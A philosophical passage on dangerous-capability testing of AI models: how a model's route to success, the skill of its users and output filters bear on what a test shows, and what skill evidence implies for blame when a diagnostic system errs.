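How a model succeeds still matters for predicting what other harm it could do. A model that can only repeat published instructions is less likely to help with a weapon that nobody has described. A safety tester might therefore treat any success as a warning and then investigate how the model succeeded to estimate how far the danger extends.

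She also has to decide whose ability to test. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with a model's help even if the model couldn't create it alone. They also consider a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model would keep its general ability, but the model and filter together would lack it. So tests of the filtered product would be poor evidence of what could happen if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter.

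The tester can make these decisions without settling whether the system is an agent, but decisions about praise and blame may require an answer. If a hospital's diagnostic system makes a fatal mistake, evidence of its skill can help explain what went wrong and judge whether the doctor was reasonable to trust it. That evidence won't show that the system is to blame, because Keshet's conditions for responsibility concern commitment and authorship, and even a highly skilled system might have neither.
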